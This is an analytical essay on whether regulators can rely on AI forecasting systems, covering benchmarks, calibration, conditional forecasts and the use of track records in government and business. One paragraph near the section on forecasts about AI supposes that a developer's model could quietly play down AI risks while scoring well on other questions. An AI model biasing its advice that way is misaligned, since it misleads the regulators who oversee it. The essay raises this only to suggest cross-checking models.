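The forecasters a regulator scores on questions such as cybercrime losses can include AI systems. Several now forecast ordinary political and economic events about as accurately as superforecasters, at far lower cost. Whether a regulator should rely on them depends on how strictly they were tested and whether a score from last season applies to the version on sale today.

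### How a system makes a forecast

Most of these systems consist of large language models inside a program that organises their work, known as a scaffold or harness. Cassi, from the company Cassi AI, was the leading system in July 2026. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves current information and filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
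3. Several language models make forecasts from the rest.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The main advantage of AI systems over people is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a system from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

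Many developers then adjust the result with a formula called Platt scaling. If p is the system's probability, the adjusted probability p′ is given by

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

where a and b come from its results on earlier questions. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. When a is 0, this is the same as the extremizing that the Good Judgment Project used.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses by Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. It also estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the top 15 prize-winners spent around $1.40 per question.

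### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems 500 questions per round before anyone knows the answers. A program generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The main score is an index:

100 × (1 − √B)

B is the average Brier score after a correction for the difficulty of the questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Harford gives these figures from autumn 2026:

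| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

The gap between AI and superforecasters had closed quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. If the trend continued, AI would catch up in about November 2026.

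In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If a system were exactly as good as the superforecasters, it would fall at least as far behind them as Google DeepMind's did about one time in seven. The data therefore can't rule out that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, but they don't prove it. On the market questions alone, Cassi was the first AI system the institute had named as ranking above the superforecasters.

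### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* compares bots with ten Pro Forecasters, whom the site chooses for their past accuracy and clear explanations. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. The professionals had three days and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using questions that the professionals had not answered, then compared the two teams on 99 others. Because the questions were separate, the bots' scores in the comparison don't include the luck that helped them get selected. This avoids a problem with FFI's comparison in Norway.

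The forecast of each team on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a question where the professionals had given the actual outcome a 70% probability.

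| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability if the professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so it could easily be luck. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a real advantage. Four individual professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

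The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to anyone, including bots. The best bot came eighth out of 549 in the summer of 2025. A year later an AI won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, while the contest was still running, bots held five of the top ten places.

A cup win is weaker evidence than the FutureEval result. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports Wilson's reasons for caution about the previous year's contest. The contest had only 60 questions, and most contestants were amateurs, some of whom answered just a few. It also awarded points for coverage as well as accuracy, which favours machines because they don't tire or take holidays. In the spring 2026 cup, only 54 of 1,130 people forecast on more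 than three quarters of the questions. Luck could explain one bot finishing first in such a field, but it is a less convincing explanation for five bots in the top ten.

### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally work together and update theirs. The institute that runs ForecastBench corrects for the AI systems and superforecasters having answered different questions, but acknowledges that the correction becomes less reliable over time.

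These objections to ForecastBench are reasonable, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts. They apply much less to FutureEval, whose professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and can talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads in Metaculus's contests as evidence in favor of human forecasters, but those leads date from 2024 and 2025. The ForecastBench comparison also helps the humans in one way, because the superforecasters' score is that of their group's median forecast rather than a typical member's, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report pointed out.

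The institute planned a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in his October column that it was still gathering human forecasts. In late November, Alexander still cited the July comparison as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

#### Copying the market

The other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment adds that when the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market.

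Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The index on market questions shows how much the price helps:

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
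| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The simple models' forecasts were less accurate than the price they were given. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and both they and Cassi apparently improved on it.

The count of 442 makes the field look worse than it is, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price forecasters saw. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored higher than they would have by copying the older price. Tested on its own, Cassi also beat the later price, with a p-value of 0.004. Dominus considers that test fair because the institute had singled out Cassi in advance. But the institute had singled it out for topping the same leaderboard, so some of its lead may be luck.

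Some developers say their systems make money in prediction markets, which they could not do by copying market prices. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim, made to Alexander, that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. At fair odds, the chance of doing that by luck is at most about 1 in 57,000. If the story is accurate, it is good evidence of skill, but founders with losses are less likely to mention them.

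Most questions about technology risk have no market, so a regulator needs to know whether an adviser forecasts well without one, rather than whether it can beat one. FutureEval is more reassuring on this point, because the bots tied with professionals whose forecasts they couldn't see, though they could still have found prices elsewhere for some questions. A regulator could settle the matter by testing a system on questions that nobody else has published.

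### What a machine's record is worth

An agency can give an AI system a much longer test than it could give a person. At $1.40 each, 3,000 questions would cost about $4,200. If two systems' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores on this test would be at most 0.0018 by MacKay's formula. A gap of 0.004 would then be good evidence that one system is better. With only 100 questions, the gap would have to be 0.02. Hundreds of questions generated from the same few series of share prices would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

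#### New versions

A person's skill changes slowly, so last year's score is still informative, but an AI company can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the name. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new system on its main leaderboard, and the developer may release another in that time. FutureEval lets developers change their bots during a season, so one score can cover several versions.

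Keeping the old version doesn't solve the problem, because its knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. An agency could require its supplier to keep the old version available unchanged. The agency could then run both versions on the same open questions before switching to the new one. The comparison would take a few months for short-range questions, but for forecasts five years ahead, every version would be obsolete before it had a record.

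#### Answers that leak

Testing a new version on past events can't reliably replace waiting for new outcomes, because the model's training data may include the outcome, or its searches may return an article written afterwards. Instructing the model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem.

Such leaks make published claims hard to trust. One early system appeared to beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, but the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. AIA Forecaster is a more careful system, but its developers still found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. That share is small, but a single article can give away an answer. Past events are useful for developing a system, but an agency choosing an adviser should count only forecasts the system made before the outcome was known.

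#### Panels of similar machines

An agency that consults many AI systems to reduce errors may do better by choosing them on their track records. In the summer FutureEval, the ten best bots together nearly tied with the professionals, scoring −0.26, while all 274 together clearly lost, scoring −12.08. On a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, those scores are equivalent to giving it 69.8% and 62%.

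The weaker bots probably shared errors, though the median forecast of a large group also tends to be too cautious. The best bots are not very independent either. In Metaculus's spring survey of developers, the ten highest-placed respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Some developers add a model from another company to reduce the overlap in errors, even if that model is less accurate by itself.

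#### Caps on extreme forecasts

Some of the methods that win tournaments are unsuitable for rare disasters. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winners set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' forecasts, and those who did tended to score higher. These limits reduce the damage when a bot misreads a question. Some bots mistake an open question for a settled one and give a forecast close to 0 or 100%.

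But a system that never forecasts a probability below 1% has to give the same annual probability for an accident that happens once a century and one that happens once in a million years. This limit would barely lower its tournament score, so the agency has to ask how the system treats very small probabilities.

### Forecasts about AI itself

AI forecasters have so far had the same trouble as people in predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one that September. He adds that some experts doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem. Even so, an agency that used AI systems to check its superforecasters on this question would have got the same low estimate from both.

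The way developers build and test these systems may lead them to underestimate change. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most tournaments. In the spring season, the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was "no". A system with a good record on such questions may have learned to expect little change, which is the mistake most forecasters have made about AI.

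An agency could test for this by scoring systems separately on AI questions, such as next quarter's benchmark results or the number of reported incidents. Testing systems would be cheaper than testing people, and the agency could learn within a year which systems are too slow. But no system would have a longer record on catastrophes than a person. Officials also want to know what would happen under each policy they are considering, and Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional forecasts.

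A good general record therefore justifies using an AI system for ordinary questions related to AI risk, such as how fast companies will adopt a new model or whether a law will pass. It doesn't justify trusting the system's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe over a human expert's, because neither the system nor the expert has been tested on anything similar.

Google DeepMind and xAI develop some of the best forecasting systems, and many independent bots run on OpenAI's models. All three companies also have a conflict of interest, because what regulators believe about AI risk would affect them. If a model played down the dangers of AI but was otherwise accurate, its score on elections and share prices would not reveal the bias. A regulator could ask models from several companies the same questions about AI, including models it can run on its own computers, and seek an explanation wherever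 the answers differ. This comparison would still miss any bias that all the models shared.

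## Whether more accurate advice leads to better decisions

Accurate advisers, human or machine, are useful to an agency only if their forecasts sometimes change what it does. Whether they do depends on how the downsides of acting compare with the harm it would prevent, and on whether anyone in charge uses the forecasts.

### When a forecast changes the choice

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the probability of the loss is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the precaution pays when

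p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 5%. If an adviser persuades the agency to double its estimate from 1% to 2%, the agency should still do nothing. Raising the estimate from 3% to 8% changes the decision. If 8% is right, the agency spends 1 on the precaution instead of losing 1.6 on average, a saving of 0.6.

An agency can use the same arithmetic to work out what advice is worth before buying it. Say it currently believes 3%, so it does nothing and expects to lose 0.6. It thinks a better adviser has a one in five chance of telling it 8% and will otherwise tell it 1.75%. It would take the precaution only in the first case, so its expected cost would be

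0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48

Consulting the adviser is therefore worth up to 12% of the price of the precaution. If she only ever said 2% or 4%, her advice would be worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it was.

Brier scores only loosely reflect the losses from following inaccurate advice. Saying r when the true probability is p adds (r − p)² to an adviser's expected score. This is twice the average loss from following the adviser, as a share of L, if the client's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. But a regulator of catastrophic risks mostly has thresholds close to zero. Saying 3% when the true probability is 8% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, yet in the example it costs the agency 60% of the price of the precaution. An agency could also score advisers by what following them would have cost at its own thresholds.

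Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND and a former head of IARPA, has argued that even small improvements in accuracy are valuable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes him as saying that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were multi-trillion-dollar decisions, so one more percentage point of accuracy would be worth tens of billions. This can only be true as an average over many decisions, because most would be the same without the extra point and the gain comes from the few that it changes.

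Iraq may have been one of the few cases in which more accurate advice would have changed the decision. In Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, a former British intelligence officer follows Tetlock in arguing that it was fair to conclude from the evidence that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but a mistake to be so certain. The officer suggests that with less certainty, the case might not have met the threshold for war. Nobody can check this, because no government had stated its threshold.

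### Two estimates of AI catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median expert put it at 12%. A precaution that is worth taking only if the chance exceeds 5% is justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters', so a government's choice of which group to follow determines whether it takes the precaution.

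Real precautions remove only part of a risk. If a precaution removes a share s of the risk, the threshold rises to C / (sL). The table applies this formula to a safety rule that would remove a tenth of the risk.

| Cost of the rule, as a share of the loss | Threshold | On the superforecasters' estimate | On the experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.5% | 5% | Reject | Adopt |
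| 2% | 20% | Reject | Reject |

Only the decision on the middle rule depends on which group's estimate the government uses. The government could average the two estimates, since neither group's record shows that it is better at judging catastrophes. The plain average is 7.1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which the Good Judgment Project used, gives 5.2%. Both would justify the middle rule, but if the threshold were 6%, only the plain average would.

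The government also has to estimate s, and a mistake there can matter just as much. If the rule removes a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, every threshold in the table doubles. The estimates of 2.13% and 12% don't help the government estimate s, because they are forecasts of what will happen and don't measure how much a rule would change it.

### Conditional forecasts and betting on policies

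A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated event occurs or someone takes a stated action. For example, a regulator might ask for the chance of a serious accident if it licenses a reactor and the chance if it refuses. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) report that climate and security experts at a University of Pennsylvania conference strongly wanted better forecasts about possible policies.

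In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposes a system of government in which voters set the goals and betting markets determine which policies to adopt. Elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare. Speculators would bet on how high welfare would be if a policy were adopted and how high it would be otherwise. If the market prices implied higher welfare with the policy, the government would adopt it. Everyone who had bet on the option not taken would get their money back.

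Hanson's system, known as futarchy, would be an extreme form of record-based selection, in which successful traders would gain influence over the law without anyone appointing them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* notes that the idea has gained little traction in practice, and that people have long worried about manipulation, oligarchy and how to define welfare.

#### When the decision is itself a clue

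A more basic problem affects every conditional forecast, whether from a market or a single adviser. Suppose 10% of a country's high-security laboratories have a serious hidden fault. Extra safeguards halve the yearly chance of an accident, from 20% to 10% in a faulty laboratory and from 1% to 0.5% in a sound one. Inspectors order safeguards for 90% of the faulty laboratories and 10% of the sound ones. The forecasters know these figures, but not which laboratories are faulty.

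| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conditional forecast for a laboratory | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Accident rate if every laboratory were treated this way | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Half of the laboratories with safeguards are faulty, so as a group they have more accidents than laboratories without safeguards. A regulator who wrongly took the first row to show the effect of the safeguards would abolish them, and accidents would become more common.

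About 5.3% of the laboratories with safeguards do have accidents, so the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and nobody with the same information could expect a better Brier score. An adviser can therefore have a perfect record on conditional questions and still give a misleading picture of what the policy does, so choosing advisers by that record doesn't solve the problem.

In Alexander's political example, the Democrats win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy the following year doesn't show that electing them did any harm. The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same weakness. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an imaginary US presidential election in which a society governed by futarchy makes the wrong decision for this reason. Forecasts about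 technology could easily go wrong in the same way. Governments are most likely to pause a technology after alarming news, so disaster could be more likely given a pause than without one, even if pausing helps.

In the laboratory example, the forecasts rank the options in the wrong order, so they fail even the looser standard of some defenders of futarchy, who reply that a market needn't measure a policy's effect exactly as long as it ranks the options correctly. The error would disappear if the forecasters knew everything the inspectors knew, so an agency should share its evidence before asking for conditional forecasts.

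The regulator could also give safeguards to some laboratories by lottery and pay out bets only on those, so that having safeguards would no longer be a sign of a fault. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight accepts that markets can be made to reveal causes but calls the methods "painful". A regulator might tolerate a lottery for routine inspections but would not use one to license a powerful AI model.

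Another remedy is to ask separate questions for each possible cause of the decision, such as the chance of an accident in a faulty laboratory with and without safeguards. With ten yes-or-no factors, this means forecasting 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that it would be crazy to ask people to do this, but that using an AI system would only make the bill somewhat larger. At least one company tries something like it, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The test should show whether the systems can distinguish what causes an outcome from what merely helps predict it, but not whether they would identify the right factors in the real world.

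### US intelligence after the ACE tournament

The US intelligence agencies have had scored forecasts for longer than almost anyone else. They funded the ACE tournament and, from 2010, ran the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network, where 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts for points rather than money.

Very few of those forecasts reached a decision-maker. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or the tournament. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times in its existence. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module to analysts, but none of the 25 knew of any attempt to put forecasts from polls, the method that won the tournament, into a finished report.

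No agency took on the market permanently. One official told the researchers that in government, no one takes charge of something that everyone is responsible for. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took the market over and then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a working system was outside its job of researching new methods. The funding ran out in 2020.

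Of the people they interviewed, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics such as this, 56% blamed a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned that the tools were hard to use, and another 8% that they were hard to understand. One former analyst had assumed the forecasters were people "who did not have an actual job." These are opinions, mostly from people the researchers already knew through forecasting projects, so they are better evidence that the agencies made little use of the forecasts than of the reasons for it.

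The lack of interest may have been partly justified. One official argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The difference doesn't matter when the probability at which the decision would change lies outside that range. Another official thought the platforms made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." Mandel also questioned the study that found the market more accurate than written reports.

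Policymakers also tend to ask questions that nobody can score, such as whether China will become more aggressive. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes a method for handling such questions from Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA. Forecasters estimate the chance that China would seize an island by a certain date if it were becoming more aggressive, and the chance if it were not. If they say 10% and 2%, a seizure would multiply the odds of growing aggression by five. Conditional forecasts are safe for this purpose because the analyst needs evidence of growing aggression, not an estimate of a policy's effect. Foretell, a project at Georgetown University, used the method to track technological competition between the United States and China, but it was too early to tell whether it worked.

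Ciocca and colleagues list 14 US government forecasting programmes since 1994, of which 11 had closed by the end of 2021. One, on science and technology, ran from 2013 to 2015. Many were research projects with a planned end, so closure doesn't mean failure, but some weren't designed for a particular user. The National Intelligence Council tried again in 2022 with a public platform called INFER, which has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND (2025) says the initiative aims to inform policy decisions, but this doesn't show that it has done so.

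### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government started its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, run by the office that sets standards for intelligence analysis. By April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had taken part. About 200 of them forecast regularly, using only public information. The site ranked users by accuracy and kept them anonymous, so a junior data scientist could argue with a veteran ambassador. One aim was to identify people with good records who could help in a crisis.

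The Economist gives one example of the forecasts having an effect. In October 2020, forecasters' answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought. Other officials then looked more closely, and the forecasters turned out to be right. The forecasts were also "trickling into" the work of teams on COVID-19 and counter-terrorism. The platform therefore seems to have changed what some officials paid attention to. There is no public account of it changing a decision, and Arc Digital notes that the platform's results are not public.

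Later statements are no more specific. INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar, which by then had 2,000 forecasters, would ask the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. One of INFER's researchers credited both platforms with a "positive impact" on policy, but the announcement contains no example.

In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply a forecasting platform. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that Cosmic Bazaar has ended, though its work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Ingber's source is Adam Siegel, whose company wrote the software. He also describes a Swedish site, Glimt, where the public answers questions from Ukrainian officials, and says that some of the results go into Ukraine's intelligence analysis. Officials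 who write their own questions are more likely to need the answers. But Siegel's firm sells forecasting software, and he gives no example of a decision that the answers changed.

### Companies that closed their markets

Companies have a stronger motive than governments to keep anything that improves their decisions. Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs have tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on matters affecting the business. Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland reviewed the research on such markets, and *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* summarises their review. Many of the markets improved accuracy, but most organisations that tried one stopped using it, and the reviewers advise most companies against starting one.

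One of the reviewers' reasons is that it is hard to write questions that are both clear enough to settle and relevant to an important decision. Answering the questions takes employees' time, and taking part can damage managers' reputations in particular. They also think academics have overstated the benefits.

These closures are some evidence that the extra accuracy wasn't worth its cost. 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* similarly argues that if forecasting methods in general were very profitable, competition between firms should have spread them, but adds that US gambling law may have held prediction markets back. The evidence is also weaker when applied to simple scoring of advisers, which doesn't require a market or the whole staff to take part.

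### Explanations during the pandemic

According to the forecaster Michael Story, quoted by the Institute for Progress, some of the most useful things Dominic Cummings received were explanations rather than forecasts. Cummings was the British prime minister's chief adviser when COVID-19 arrived. He should have been an ideal user of forecasts, since he had endorsed Tetlock's book and hired a superforecaster to work in Downing Street.

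Story's account is second-hand and doesn't identify any decision that the explanations changed. But it fits the arithmetic of precautions. A forecast of case numbers is an estimate of p, but an official choosing between closing schools and closing borders needs to know how much each would reduce p. An explanation of how the virus spreads helps the official estimate those reductions, and it can suggest precautions that nobody had thought of. US officials asked for similar explanations. One told Ciocca and colleagues that he or she would want to know the evidence behind a forecast, including whatever was "dampening the likelihood".

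An agency that selects advisers only by their scores could therefore end up with people who are good at estimating p but poor at explaining their estimates. Metaculus already chooses its Pro Forecasters for clear explanations as well as accuracy. An agency could do the same, or ask its best forecasters for the estimate and its specialists to explain the mechanism. It should be careful with the explanations, though, because a vivid story can persuade officials even if it is false. The Economist suggests that a colourful psychological profile of Xi Jinping is more likely than a percentage to resonate with a president.

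### No experiment has measured decisions

No known experiment has compared decision-makers whose advisers were chosen by track record with decision-makers whose advisers were chosen in the usual way, either on their decisions or on the results. The tournaments measured the accuracy of forecasts, not their effect on decisions. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that little is known about the extent to which better forecasting improves decisions in practice, especially in large institutions. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* adds that the tournaments also didn't measure the cost of the methods, so an agency can't yet compare it with the benefit.

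Such an experiment would be possible where an agency makes many similar decisions. A safety inspectorate could randomly divide its sites into two groups, choose advisers by track record for one and by seniority for the other, and compare the total cost of precautions and accidents in each group. If 3% of sites have a serious incident each year and better advice would reduce that to 2%, the inspectorate would need about 3,800 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It could use fewer sites if it measured decisions instead, such as how often inspectors order safeguards at sites that later prove to be faulty.

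Regulators don't have thousands of advanced AI models or engineered microbes to divide in this way. They could instead review old decisions and work out what each adviser's forecasts would have led them to do, given their own thresholds for action, and at what cost. But that calculation assumes officials would have acted on the forecasts, and the US agencies mostly didn't.

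## Appointing and promoting people by results

If officials ignore good forecasts, a government could put the forecasters themselves in charge. But a forecasting record covers only part of that job.

### What a person in charge does

The director of an agency that inspects 200 chemical plants, for example, can have an adviser estimate the chance of an accident. But she has to decide how bad an accident would be, including how much injuries to nearby residents count against a local employer's costs. She also thinks of precautions nobody had listed, negotiates with companies and the finance ministry, and gets her inspectors to carry out the plan.

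Her results are harder to score than forecasts. They depend on circumstances she didn't choose, such as the age of the plants, and on what would have happened without her:

director's effect = accidents under whoever would otherwise have had the job − accidents under her

A director's accident record is hard to judge because nobody can observe the accidents that would have happened under someone else, and because luck strongly affects the count. Suppose a director oversees 200 plants, and each plant has a 3% chance of a serious accident each year under an ordinary director and 2% under an excellent one. The ordinary director can expect six accidents a year and the excellent one four, but in about one year in five the excellent director would have more. If she leaves after four years, the government has only four annual totals to judge her by.

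No one seems to have tested whether good forecasters make good directors. Researchers have studied selection by results in sales, fund management and Chinese local government, where performance is easier to measure.

### Salespeople who became managers

The Peter principle comes from a satirical book of 1969, which held that every employee "tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Economists use the term for firms that promote whoever is best at their current job, at the expense of choosing the best managers. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested the idea on 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011. (Some accounts give different figures because they rely on an earlier version, which covered 214 firms according to NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018).)

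Firms promoted people for their sales. Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues raised the chance of promotion by 32%, and a team's top seller was almost three times as likely as the average worker to become a manager.

Benson and colleagues assessed the new managers by comparing each subordinate's sales under different managers, adjusting for changes that affected the whole firm, so a manager got no credit for taking over a strong team. Managers who had sold twice as much as others before promotion had subordinates who sold 6.1% less.

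That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance and covers only people whom firms chose to promote. Firms may have promoted some mediocre sellers because they noticed another quality in them, so mediocre sellers in general might not manage any better than strong ones.

The researchers addressed this by studying borderline promotions. Firms promote more people in some months than in others, so someone promoted in a month with many openings might have missed out in a month with few. If firms chose people only for their ability to manage, borderline candidates should have turned out to be about equally good managers, whatever their earlier sales. The table converts the study's estimates into percentages.

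| Sales before promotion | Effect on each subordinate's sales, compared with the firm's average manager |
|---|---|
| Top third | −40% |
| Middle third | −2% |
| Bottom third | +85% |

The individual estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for the bottom third could be close to zero. But chance alone would produce differences this large between the groups only about four times in a thousand. Firms apparently accepted worse managers if those managers had been good at selling.

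Benson and colleagues also estimated that subordinates would have sold about 30% more if each firm had promoted the team member with the best predicted results as a manager. Even a teammate chosen at random would have done slightly better than the person the firm picked. People who had shared sales with many colleagues seemed to make better managers, although the evidence is only suggestive, and firms were less likely to promote them.

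In these firms, the best sellers made worse managers than the other sellers, including when they took over teams they had never worked in. Regression to the mean after a lucky year, a rival explanation that the economist Edward Lazear has pointed out, would not produce this result by itself. If luck were the only cause, the best sellers would still be the best managers on average, but by a smaller margin than their records had suggested.

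The firms may still have had good reasons for their choices. Workers who had outsold a newly promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later. Promoting the best seller also gives everyone a reason to sell, and the 30% estimate does not include that benefit. Firms gave sales less weight where managers ran larger teams and a bad manager could do more damage.

This evidence doesn't show that good forecasters would make bad directors, because selling may reward a solitary competitiveness that is harmful in a manager, and forecasting may not. But sales figures are an unusually clear record from a job close to the one firms were filling, and higher sales still predicted worse management. A government that wants to appoint directors by forecasting score should first check how people with good scores have done as directors. It would also lose a forecaster with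 each appointment, just as a firm loses the sales of anyone it promotes.

### Fund managers who stay in the same job

Investment fund managers provide a cleaner test of whether decision-makers' results reflect lasting skill, because their job doesn't change. Their results are also frequent, public and easy to compare with the market.

If 1,000 managers each have an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row by luck, so researchers check whether those managers continue to beat it in later years.

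US share funds that did well one year tended to do well the next, and earlier researchers had attributed this to managers' "hot hands". Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, found that fund expenses and common movements in share prices explained almost all of this persistence. Shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for a while, and last year's best funds tend to hold a lot of them. The worst funds, however, went on doing badly by more than these factors could explain. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, extended the analysis to later years and no longer found the persistence.

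Records can also mislead when they leave out those who failed. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found that funds that closed had mostly done badly for several years. Leaving them out overstated average returns by 0.43% a year in five-year samples and about 1% a year in samples of more than fifteen years. A ministry could make the same mistake if it judged a way of choosing directors only by those still in office, since those who failed may have left.

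Fund managers' results may understate how long skill lasts in public office, because other investors compete away the advantage from whatever a good manager discovers. A chemical regulator who finds a better way to inspect valves can keep using it. But there is far less data on regulators' performance, and it is harder to correct for their circumstances. Carhart's results suggest that a poor record may be more informative than a good one, at least where high costs or bad habits persist. If so, a government might do better to use results to decide whom not to reappoint than to choose the best candidate.

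### Promotion by growth in China

China appeared to choose its rulers by results. According to an extensive literature, the Communist Party promoted the local leaders whose economies grew fastest, and competition between them helped explain decades of rapid growth.

Later research has cast doubt on whether China promotes officials for economic growth. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, collected data on the leaders of prefectures, the level of government below the province, and found no evidence that growth led to promotion. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, found that having worked with central leaders improved provincial officials' chances of promotion between 1978 and 2020, while economic performance did not. However, some research still finds that city Party secretaries have better promotion prospects when their cities grow faster.

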